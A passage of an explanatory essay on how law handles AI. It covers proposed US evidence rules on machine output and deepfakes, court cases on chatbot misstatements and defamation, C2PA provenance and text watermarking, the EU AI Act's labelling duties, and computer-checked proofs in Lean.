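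On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, said at the May meeting that defenders were already seeing such evidence.

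Owens's example was Cellebrite, a company whose tools copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may not need an expert. But if police then feed the messages into an AI tool that infers who was working with whom, it is doing an analyst's job, and Owens thinks a court should be able to require an expert to support the tool's conclusions.

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has worked on the rule from the start, draws the same line between extracting data and analysing it. A rule based on that distinction would not cover faxes, and it would not have to define AI. The redraft's definition of AI, taken from a 2020 statute, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans, which seems to include an ordinary satnav.

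Roth also wanted judges to be able to excuse late notice for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that he will need an expert. She assumed that a party could sometimes "provide" an expert without bringing one to court, since experts already give their views in writing at some reliability hearings. Accepting written views would make the rule cheaper to follow, but it would remove the chance to question the expert.

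She argued mainly that a judge can currently admit an analytical conclusion from Cellebrite's software through a lay witness, without scrutinizing it under Rule 702. The Justice Department is probably right that a careful judge could find a way to prevent this. But the text of Rule 702 is little help to that judge, because it describes what a witness must show, and a program isn't a witness. If the department is right that Rule 702 already applies, a rule saying so would change little for well-prepared prosecutors, except that the redraft would also require an expert.

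Neither side offered a count of how often this happens. A lack of reported decisions doesn't show that it is rare, because a judge rules on such evidence only if the opposing lawyer recognises that software produced the conclusion and objects.

### Videos that may be fake

The committee has a second draft, Rule 901(c), for evidence that one party presents as genuine and the other says was made by a machine. At present, a party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic. Testimony from a witness who says he recognises the people in the video is usually enough, even though he would also recognise them in a good deepfake.

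Under the draft, a party challenging a video as a deepfake would have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated it with generative AI. The party offering the video would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely authentic than not. If the judge thought there was a 40% chance that the video was real, but that a reasonable jury could find it authentic, the jury would see it under the current rules but not under the draft.

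This standard is asymmetric, since a video faked by older methods would only have to meet the lower one. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee that reviews all such proposals, asked why generative AI should be treated differently. Furman answered that deepfakes are easy to make, hard to detect and powerful in front of a jury. Several members were unconvinced and pointed out that courts have always dealt with forgeries, and that offering a fake is a crime.

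It is also hard to decide how much evidence the challenger should have to produce first. Shapiro asked how anyone could produce evidence of fabrication if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra suggested clues such as which device a file came from. Furman worried instead that a defendant might meet the threshold just by swearing that he wasn't the man in the video.

The committee decided that a rule wasn't warranted yet, partly because of a survey of federal trial judges. Of the 931 who replied, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge. This suggests that disputes are rare, but it is weaker evidence that fakes are rare, since a fake that goes undetected causes no dispute. In one case found through the survey, a defendant had fabricated recordings that led to another person's indictment. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026)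 reports that OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could cause difficulty for US courts.

### Shelving the project

In May 2026, the committee put off both drafts until a symposium with technical experts and trial lawyers on 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that, as a result, Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. Any definition of AI that the committee chooses now will probably look dated by then, which is a reason to base the rule on Roth's distinction instead.

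The project may not get that far. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it. The article cites worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking compared with the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI.

If the committee shelves Rule 707, experts who rely on AI will still have to satisfy Rule 702, and judges will decide case by case what to do when a technician brings a printout. The painter's lawyer would then have a reason to call the technician, and the poster company's lawyer would have to notice what was missing and persuade the judge to ask for it. That is a lot to expect of an overworked public defender whose client has been identified by a printout.

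## Liability for false statements by chatbots

Courts have mostly relied on the ordinary law of negligence and defamation to decide who is liable when a chatbot gives someone false information. Depending on the case, the defendant might be the chatbot's developer, the business that offered it to customers, or a user who repeated its output.

### A refund for a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of buying the ticket, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Moffatt bought flights there and back for about C$1,640 and applied within a week. Air Canada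 refused because it didn't accept retroactive applications.

The airline argued that it couldn't be liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Read literally, the argument would also have freed the airline from liability for anything its human staff told customers.

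Claims Journal (2026) reports that Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July 2026 to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Customers could presumably sue such a firm for false statements it made to them, but they could recover their losses only if the firm had money to pay them.

Rivers treated Moffatt's claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer, and it had to take reasonable care to make sure its statements were accurate. Rivers wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from "a static page or a chatbot".

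So Air Canada had to meet the same standard for its chatbot as for the rest of its website. The standard is presumably the same for staff, although Rivers never compared the chatbot with an employee. He did accept an employee's word on the price. Moffatt said someone at Air Canada had quoted about $380 each way by phone, and the airline offered no other figure.

The chatbot's answer linked to Air Canada's policy, which contradicted the answer. Air Canada said that Moffatt could have found the right information there. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. A business that deploys a chatbot therefore can't count on a link to excuse a wrong answer. Contract terms might have helped Air Canada more, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of the terms it relied on.

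Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages. (His own sums contain two slips of $10, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88.)

He had little evidence about how careful the airline had been, because the airline told him nothing about how its chatbot worked. A false sentence on an ordinary web page is good evidence of carelessness, since somebody wrote it and somebody else could have read it before publication. But a chatbot can produce a false sentence even after thorough testing. A railway that had tested its chatbot and found it right 999 times in 1,000 could argue that it had taken reasonable care, and a traveller who missed her train after a wrong answer might have to pay for her own taxi.

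The railway could easily afford to pay for such errors whether or not it had been careless. If the chatbot gave a million answers a year, 1,000 of them were wrong, and 50 of those led to a £60 taxi ride, the railway would owe £3,000 a year.

### The journalist who didn't believe ChatGPT

The chatbot misled Moffatt himself, but in defamation the injured person is someone other than the user and may never have seen the conversation. An American plaintiff must generally show that a false and damaging statement about him reached at least one other person, and that the speaker was at fault. For a private individual, fault usually means negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

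Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes the best-known case about a chatbot. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them correctly. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and it replied that it couldn't open links. He kept asking, and it produced a summary that accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation as its treasurer. The real lawsuit was about a state attorney general's treatment of the foundation. Riehl, who had a copy of the complaint, realised within 90 minutes that the summary was false and never published it.

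Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three grounds. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, and that Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the actual malice he had to prove as a public figure. Walters had also admitted that the statement had not harmed him.

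OpenAI's warnings supported the first two grounds. Cason relied on them, and on Riehl's past experience of ChatGPT's "flat-out fictional responses", to decide how a reader would understand the output. She also counted the warnings as part of the company's reasonable care, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). Walters's lawyer had argued that a prudent man wouldn't release a system that "makes up random false statements about others", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. Cason answered that this standard would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been.

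### Whether a newspaper could use the same defence

OpenAI told the court that the outcome would be the same for "a newspaper, book, or blog" (Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025). In a brief quoted by Law360, Walters compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who says she doesn't know whether a story is true and then tells it anyway.

On these facts, OpenAI was probably right, because the only reader hadn't believed the story and Walters had lost nothing. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman (2025) says Walters should never have brought the case. But if courts applied some of the court's reasoning more widely, they would hold chatbots to a lower standard than newspapers.

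A newspaper would probably be liable for a false report of embezzlement even if its front page warned that some stories might be invented, because readers would still take its stories as factual reports. People may treat chatbots the same way, since a warning didn't stop many of the students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment from following an adviser that was repeatedly wrong. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us*, doubts that, as people come to trust AI more, courts can keep assuming that users discount what chatbots tell them. Goldman points out that if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, there is no point in suing over hallucinations.

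A warning can fairly shift some of the risk to the user who reads it. But it doesn't protect the person the chatbot is talking about unless the user heeds it, as Riehl did. AEI, a Washington think tank, sees a benefit in the ruling because it encourages AI companies to disclose their products' flaws. But this sort of disclosure takes little effort. OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". That warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help anyone decide which ones to doubt.

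Cason's approach to negligence also differs from the one usually applied to newspapers. A paper that accused a man of embezzlement without making a single call would have trouble defending itself, however well it trained its reporters. Cason considered OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors across ChatGPT as a whole, although nobody had checked the statement about Walters. Her reasoning partly reflects the evidence she had. Walters offered none about what a reasonable publisher would have done, and he didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who said the company led the industry in avoiding such mistakes. Goldman objects that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard itself. Evans and colleagues saw a similar danger in judging an AI system only against its peers.

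The actual malice rule protects developers even more. Nobody at OpenAI had read the accusation before Riehl did, so nobody there could have known that it was false. A newspaper has a reporter and an editor whose emails a plaintiff can search for signs of doubt.

Riehl would have been in a worse position than OpenAI if he had published the story. Defamation law generally holds people responsible for false statements that they repeat. His experience of ChatGPT making things up helped OpenAI, but it would have been evidence that he had recklessly disregarded the truth. It is reasonable to expect a journalist with the original document on his desk to check it, but less reasonable to expect a homeowner to check what Google shows about a solar company.

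### Suits in which people may have believed the machine

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it lost customers because of false AI-generated claims about it. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company that they had cancelled their contracts after Google searches turned up a settlement with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that a letter served with the complaint put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. If the company can prove those losses, it will have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled only on procedure, holding that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court.

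Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, but later dropped the case. He then sued Google. The Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) lists 22 statements that Google's AI made between August and October 2025, including one that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google doesn't claim that any of them is true.

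In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. At this stage, Delaware judges accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether he could possibly win, so the ruling is little indication of whether he will. Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams replied that Cason had decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence, and that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. In any case, two people had approached Starbuck about what Google's AI had told them, and one seemed to believe it. Before deciding how much weight to give the disclaimers, Adams wanted to know their wording, how prominent they were and who had seen them.

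Starbuck also says that he posted about the false statements by Google's chatbot from December 2023, and that Google's legal department received two written notices from him before the first of the 22 statements. These warnings could matter more than the disclaimers. Once people at a company know that its chatbot keeps producing false accusations of crimes against a particular man, a general warning about errors is a poor excuse, and a court can examine those people's state of mind. Starbuck will still have to prove that the people responsible for the output knew about the problem and could have done something about it.

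Some of his allegations rest on the output of Google's AI, which he says included admissions that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias". Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of routinely making things up. Adams let the allegations stand because it was at least possible that the system could count its users and examine its own design. Like Copilot's output about itself in *Matter of Weber*, this is weak evidence. The precision of the number doesn't make it more credible, and Google's records would be much better evidence.

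Adams did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can. She also did not have to consider Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh and a colleague argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 does not cover content that AI generates. If they are right, developers have less protection from liability for their chatbots' false statements than social networks have for false statements by their users.

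### Google's AI summaries in Germany

In May 2026, a Munich court treated statements in Google's AI Overviews as Google's own and granted a publishing house an interim injunction over them. The order, in an English version from PPC Land (2026), covers statements that the publisher lured customers into "subscription traps" and often changed its name to avoid identification. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

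According to the editorial headnotes in the official text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), an AI Overview is Google's own content and not a mere search result, so Google is directly liable and the protections that European law gives to search engines and hosts don't apply. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court noted the summaries combined material from several websites into a structure that no single source had.

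Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Richard Connor reports for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the judges rejected both arguments. They called the overview "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content" and found that it gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. Cason had accepted a similar argument about warnings, but her case involved one reader, a well-informed journalist, whereas anyone who searched for the publisher could see the overview.

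The Munich court also chose a different remedy, ordering Google to stop making the statements. Such an order is a much smaller burden than damages and doesn't depend on anyone at the company having been careless. Google said it would appeal. If the ruling is upheld, Google will have to meet roughly the same standard as an author for its AI summaries, but not for its ordinary search results.

English courts have not yet decided who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's statement. Tedone expects that a case like Walters's would also be hard to win in England, because the claimant must show serious harm to his reputation, which is difficult if the only reader didn't believe the statement.

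### A legal duty to tell the truth

All these cases require an injured person who can sue. If a chatbot gives two million people a slightly wrong account of a medieval war, nobody has a claim. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell call this kind of error "careless speech" in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). The term covers plausible, confident answers that contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. One such answer may do little harm, but they think many together could gradually damage science, education and the shared facts that democracies depend on.

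"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds only limited duties of truth in European law, most of them confined to particular sectors. It proposes a broader duty for developers of language models, drawing on the obligations of scientists, teachers, libraries and archives, and on a German case that held Google liable for its autocomplete suggestions. Developers would have to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes.

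Making developers liable for their chatbots' false statements would set a stricter standard than most people face, since the law doesn't generally punish someone for getting a historical fact wrong. Libraries and teachers are a better comparison than ordinary speakers, because people consult chatbots for the same reasons they consult a reference desk. A developer also supplies answers to millions of people at once.

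The free-speech objection is strongest in the United States. The actual malice rule protects many false statements about public figures, so that people who are trying to report the truth don't have to fear a lawsuit over every mistake. A duty that also covered harmless falsehoods would leave much less room for error. The reply that such rules don't restrict human speech is again weaker when people use a chatbot to write. Somebody would also have to decide what is true, which creates the risk of capture that Evans and colleagues describe. Democratic processes can help decide which subjects need the most care, but they can't establish facts such as whether a drug works.

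The other objection is that no developer can comply, because language models still make mistakes and many questions have no agreed answer. A duty to make only true statements would have the effect Cason feared, making developers liable however careful they were. A duty to take reasonable steps is more realistic. Without waiting for an injured person to sue, a regulator could require a developer to measure and publish its error rates and fix the worst problems.

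The easiest duty to justify is correcting a specific falsehood after someone reports it, as a good newspaper does. This is harder for a chatbot's developer, who has to stop the same claim from returning in answers to differently worded questions, than for a newspaper, which can amend one article. In the Munich case, Google had already received a formal legal warning when another search, on 10 February 2026, produced much the same accusations.

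## Marking the origin of machine-made content

A court can hold a company liable for a machine's false statement only if someone knows whose machine produced it. Moffatt got the wrong answer on Air Canada's own website, so the source was clear. But a paragraph pasted from a chatbot into a blog post, or a generated picture passed from phone to phone, has no obvious sign of its source. Companies and lawmakers are trying to fix this with provenance, a record of where content came from and what has happened to it since. The record can be a signed file attached to the content or a watermark, a faint pattern in the content itself.

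### Following a photograph from camera to reader

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes an open standard for signed records. Users know them as Content Credentials.

Suppose a photojournalist photographs a flooded railway station with a camera that supports the standard. The camera records statements about the picture, such as its time and place. It also calculates a hash, a short string of characters that depends on the whole picture, so changing a single pixel would produce a different string. It then signs both with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key could have made it.

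When the photojournalist crops and brightens the picture, the camera's hash no longer matches it. Her editing program therefore creates a new record, which lists the edits, contains a new hash and includes the camera's record as history. The program signs this record with its own key. The newspaper's picture desk and publishing system can add their own records in the same way.

A reader's app recalculates the hash of the published picture, compares it with the signed hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. If every check passes, the app shows a badge and the reader can view the picture's history. If someone has painted a boat into the floodwater since the newspaper signed the picture, the hashes differ and the check fails.

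The earlier history is harder to check. The published file doesn't usually contain the original, uncropped picture, so the reader's app can't recalculate its hash. When the photojournalist opened the original, the editing program checked it and recorded the result, which the reader has to trust. If someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the history won't include the crop, and whoever signs the next version implicitly vouches for it.

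C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity. But the signing key normally belongs to the camera or program, and only optional extensions cover the photographer's identity. There are good reasons to leave names out, since someone who films police violence may be in danger if the file identifies her. Without names, though, a valid record may show which tools handled a picture but not that any particular person vouches for it.

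### When a platform strips the record

Suppose the newspaper posts the picture on a social network that compresses it and discards the attached record. Readers still see the flooded station but can't find out which camera took the picture, when it was taken, what the editors changed or who signed it. They also can't tell it apart from a picture that never had a record. Reattaching the record wouldn't help, because compression has changed the file and the hash no longer matches.

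C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the record online and link it to the picture through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, which identifies a picture by its appearance. A reader's app can then find the record even if the platform has removed it from the file. This works only if someone stored the record and the app knows where to look. The compressed copy still won't match the original hash, so the reader may have to compare the two pictures herself to see whether anyone has changed what the picture shows.

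Even a complete record leaves open the most important question, which is whether the content is true. C2PA says that provenance information alone can't show this. The photojournalist may have staged the scene, or the newspaper may have put the wrong town in the caption. A camera pointed at a high-quality screen will sign a photograph of a generated picture just as it would sign one of a real flood. An image generator can also attach a valid record stating that AI made the image.

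### Why text is harder

A photograph's file has room for a record of its origin, but such a record is harder to keep with text, which people copy into emails, retype and quote in part. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a page about a software library, lists three ways to attach a record to text. Web pages can include it in their code, and structured documents can hold it in a comment. For plain text, the library writes it in invisible characters.

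Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 invisible characters called "variation selectors", which normally choose between versions of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so C2PA's scheme uses one selector for each byte of the record. The record can survive copying and pasting. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told Unicode's technical committee that the scheme breaks the standard's rules for these characters, although it probably won't disrupt searching. The record is also easy to remove, because a simple program can delete every invisible character without changing the visible text.

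A watermark avoids this problem by marking the text through its choice of words. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually have several reasonable options for the next one. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) describes a method that uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The model then becomes slightly more likely to choose green tokens. No single word looks odd, but the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

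If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, ordinary text should be about 25% green. For a text of *T* tokens with *g* green ones, the detector calculates

*z* = (*g* − 0.25*T*) / √(0.1875*T*),

which measures how far the count is above the expected number, in standard deviations. Tamim and Khan use a threshold of 4, which in theory falsely flags about one unmarked text in 30,000. To reach it, a text of 20 tokens needs 13 green ones, or 65%. A text of 200 tokens needs 75, just under 38%, and one of 1,000 needs 305, about 31%. The longer the text, the fainter the pattern can be.

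SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its own products, instead uses a secret key to give each candidate token a set of scores, then uses those scores to eliminate candidates in pairwise comparisons until one remains. The detector has the key, so it can recalculate the scores and average them over the text. As *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) explains, the detector can then estimate how likely an unmarked text would be to score as high. Detection also becomes more reliable with longer texts, because scores that are high or low by chance average out.

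Short factual answers contain little that either method can use. If the model changed the time in "The last train leaves at 23:40" to suit the watermark, it would mislead the traveller.

### What paraphrase does to a watermark

If 40% of a text's tokens are green, *z* is about 11 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 4.9 for one of 200. Suppose paraphrasing preserves the pattern in only half the tokens, and the rest are green only as often as chance predicts. The detector still finds the watermark in the longer text, where *z* falls to 5.5, but misses it in the shorter one, where *z* falls to 2.4.

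Tamim and Khan tested three watermarks, including an open-source version of SynthID-Text, by having a small language model paraphrase marked texts. The detectors missed 199 of 200 paraphrases of texts they had originally recognised. They had also missed most of the marked texts before paraphrasing. The SynthID-Text detector recognised only 6 of 30 and returned "uncertain" for the others.

That last result probably reflects the settings more than Google's system. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, a much larger study in which SynthID-Text's detection rate was 99.8% on untouched text and 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. But the studies all found that paraphrasing seriously weakens detection. In WaterPark, a single rewrite by ChatGPT reduced detection below 30% for every method tested.

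Better engineering can't entirely prevent paraphrasing from removing a watermark. *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (2024) points out that a paraphrase might happen to restore exactly what the model would have written without a watermark, leaving nothing for a detector to find. Milder changes, including some translations, can leave part of the watermark in place.

A missing watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote something. A detected watermark is better evidence of machine origin, but it isn't conclusive. Tamim and Khan's SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrases of human-written text, though the detectors for the other two watermarking methods flagged none of 237. They also note that people can forge watermarks, so someone could plant one in a genuine document to make it look machine-made.

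### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires such marks anyway. It divides the duties between providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally. The table leaves out the article's rules on emotion recognition and its exceptions for law enforcement.

| Who | What they must do | Main exceptions | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
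| Providers of chatbots and AI agents | Design them so that people know they are dealing with AI | It is already obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it, and make a detector available | Standard editing, such as correcting grammar; very short text; source code | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
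| Deployers who make deepfakes | Disclose this visibly or audibly | A lighter form of disclosure for art, satire and fiction | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployers who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered it | A human has reviewed it and someone has editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), set the later date for older systems. According to the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Nobody has to go back and mark content generated before August 2026, but anyone who publishes old AI text now may have to label it.

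The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. William Fry notes that, under the guidelines, calling a chatbot an "assistant" doesn't satisfy the duty to tell users that it is a machine, and neither does the fact that most people have heard of chatbots. An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. This is more useful than disclosing only that it is AI, because it gives people someone to complain to.

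At the station, the help-point chatbot would have to let the traveller know it is a machine. It wouldn't have to label "The last train leaves at 23:40" as AI text, because only she receives the answer. The guidelines treat a chatbot's news summary for one user the same way, because it hasn't been published. The railway could comply fully with Article 50 even if the answer were wrong and the last train had left at 23:25.

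### When a human editor removes the need for a label

The exception for edited text matters most for the comparison with human authors. According to the guidelines, someone who knows the subject must examine the substance of the text, or a responsible editor must have real control over it. Either way, that person must check the facts. Correcting the grammar doesn't count, nor does a review by another AI system. The publisher must also make public who holds editorial responsibility. The exception no longer applies if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

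In effect, a publisher can avoid the label by vouching for the text. This is close to what Sparrow and Flenady ask for, and stricter than Peter LoDuca's check of his brief for flow and grammar. But this condition may be hard to enforce. Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that news organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, the same code requires companies to document how they organise their reviews but not to record each one. A regulator who suspects that nobody read a particular article may therefore have little evidence to prove it.

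*Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argued that tracking provenance isn't feasible when editors and language models repeatedly revise the same text. The guidelines have since reduced this problem by not requiring providers to keep a full history of changes. Providers still have to make text detectable as AI output, which is difficult after several rounds of rewriting.

### The code of practice

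The code of practice, published in June 2026, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties. By 18 November it had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

The law requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no single technique currently meets all four requirements, so the code generally calls for both signed metadata and a watermark. Freshfields explains that free-form text needs only one layer of marking because it can't carry metadata, and that text under 200 tokens needs no watermark.

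The 200-token limit is optimistic. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tests detectors on passages of at least 300 tokens that models have paraphrased up to eight times. In a 200-token passage, one thorough rewrite may hide a watermark. There is also no agreed test for companies to pass, and Garina expects them to rely on their own tests at first.

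Detection is also inconvenient. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, notes that if an image has lost its metadata, fact-checkers have to upload it to each AI company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

Social networks remain a gap. The guidelines don't count a platform that only distributes other people's content as a deployer, so the Commission can only encourage it to preserve marks. Under the code, signatories should keep existing metadata, where feasible, when their AI systems transform a file. But a platform that only compresses a photograph could discard its record of origin without breaking Article 50.

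China requires more of platforms than Europe does. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, call for both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when they find one. They must also mark content as suspected AI if they find other signs of it, and let uploaders declare AI content. This should catch more unlabelled content than Europe's approach, but it also gives platforms a reason to label human work as suspected AI when they aren't sure.

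### Whether the extra duty on machines is fair

Under the guidelines, an unchecked, self-published book on climate change needs a label if AI generated it. A retired engineer who self-publishes an unchecked book on the same subject doesn't have to warn readers, even if his book contains more mistakes. Similarly, a politician doesn't have to reveal that an aide wrote her article.

The Commission justifies the difference by citing the risk of large-scale deception and manipulation. This is a good reason for disclosure in conversation, where people might otherwise mistake a chatbot for a human clerk. It is also some reason for disclosure in published text, since unchecked books are so easy to generate.

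But a label based on origin applies to true statements as well as false ones. In another of the Commission's examples, a weather service uses AI to write a storm warning and posts it on social media. It must label the warning unless a person has reviewed it. If the label makes people slightly less willing to believe the warning, as AI labels did in some experiments, it could do harm even though the forecast is right. The weather service can avoid the label by having a forecaster check each message, which takes time but also catches mistakes. I think this incentive to check is more valuable than the label.

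Readers also learn little from the label about whom to hold responsible. According to PPC Land, the marking duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, so companies shouldn't process information about the creator to meet it. This protects privacy, but it leaves a reader who finds a false claim in a marked paragraph with nobody to ask about it.

European law already has a more even-handed rule for pictures and recordings, and it is the better test where the harm is deception. The guidelines explain that a provision of the Digital Services Act, which covers very large platforms and search engines, concerns images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic, whatever tool produced them. A fake made by hand in an editing program can fall under it, as can a deepfake.

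### Marking machines or authenticating people

The alternative to marking what machines make is to authenticate what people make, for example by having cameras and newspapers sign their pictures. A forger has a reason to remove an AI mark, because a fake is more believable without it, but gains nothing by removing a newspaper's signature, since that makes a photograph less believable.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures online are machine-made. Honest users leave the marks on 180 of them, and people who want to deceive strip the marks from the other 20. A reader who assumes that every unmarked picture is real will be wrong about 20 of the 820 unmarked pictures, or 2.4%, but those are the pictures designed to fool her. Better watermarks would help, but some people will run models on their own computers with the watermark switched off.

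Authentication also has drawbacks, mostly for honest people without the right equipment. If a bystander films an accident on an old phone, the video will be unsigned, and viewers used to signed videos may dismiss it. C2PA says it doesn't intend to create two tiers of media, but it answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

Marking can still help a search engine sort millions of images that nobody is trying to disguise, and it can show readers that a striking picture is an illustration. But for a photograph that might affect an election or a trial, a signature from a known source is much better evidence than the absence of an AI mark.

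A signature on a text can show who has put their name to it and whether someone has altered it since. It can't show that a human wrote the words, because anyone can sign a chatbot's answer. A signature may therefore not satisfy someone who reads a personal essay to learn what the author really thinks. But it is nearly all a traveller needs when she looks up a train time, since she doesn't care whether a clerk or a machine typed "23:40" as long as the railway stands behind it. She should still check the date, because the signature on last winter's timetable remains valid.

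## AI proofs released with a computer check

In mathematics, a machine can supply all the evidence for its claim along with the claim. A proof sets out the steps from accepted starting points to a conclusion, so a reader who can follow it doesn't have to trust its author. By contrast, a railway's signature on a timetable shows who is responsible for it but can't prove that the train will run. In 2026, AI companies released proofs of famous conjectures in a form that a computer can check, which is far more evidence than people usually offer for their claims.

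### What Lean checks

The companies mostly use Lean, a program known as a proof assistant. An author writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in Lean's formal language, usually building on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that people have already translated into Lean. One part of Lean, the elaborator, fills in details that the author left out. A simpler part, the kernel, then checks every step against the rules of logic, and the check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

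In *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, the mathematician Emily Riehl gives an example of the kind of error a computer check catches. One of her students asked Google's Gemini whether the orthogonal matrices form a subspace. Gemini correctly defined an orthogonal matrix as one whose transpose is its inverse, but answered yes, partly on the grounds that the zero matrix is orthogonal. The zero matrix has no inverse, so the proof checker Lean would have rejected that step. Models are far better at mathematics now, but a single bad step can still invalidate a long proof that looks convincing.

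### What a reader still has to trust

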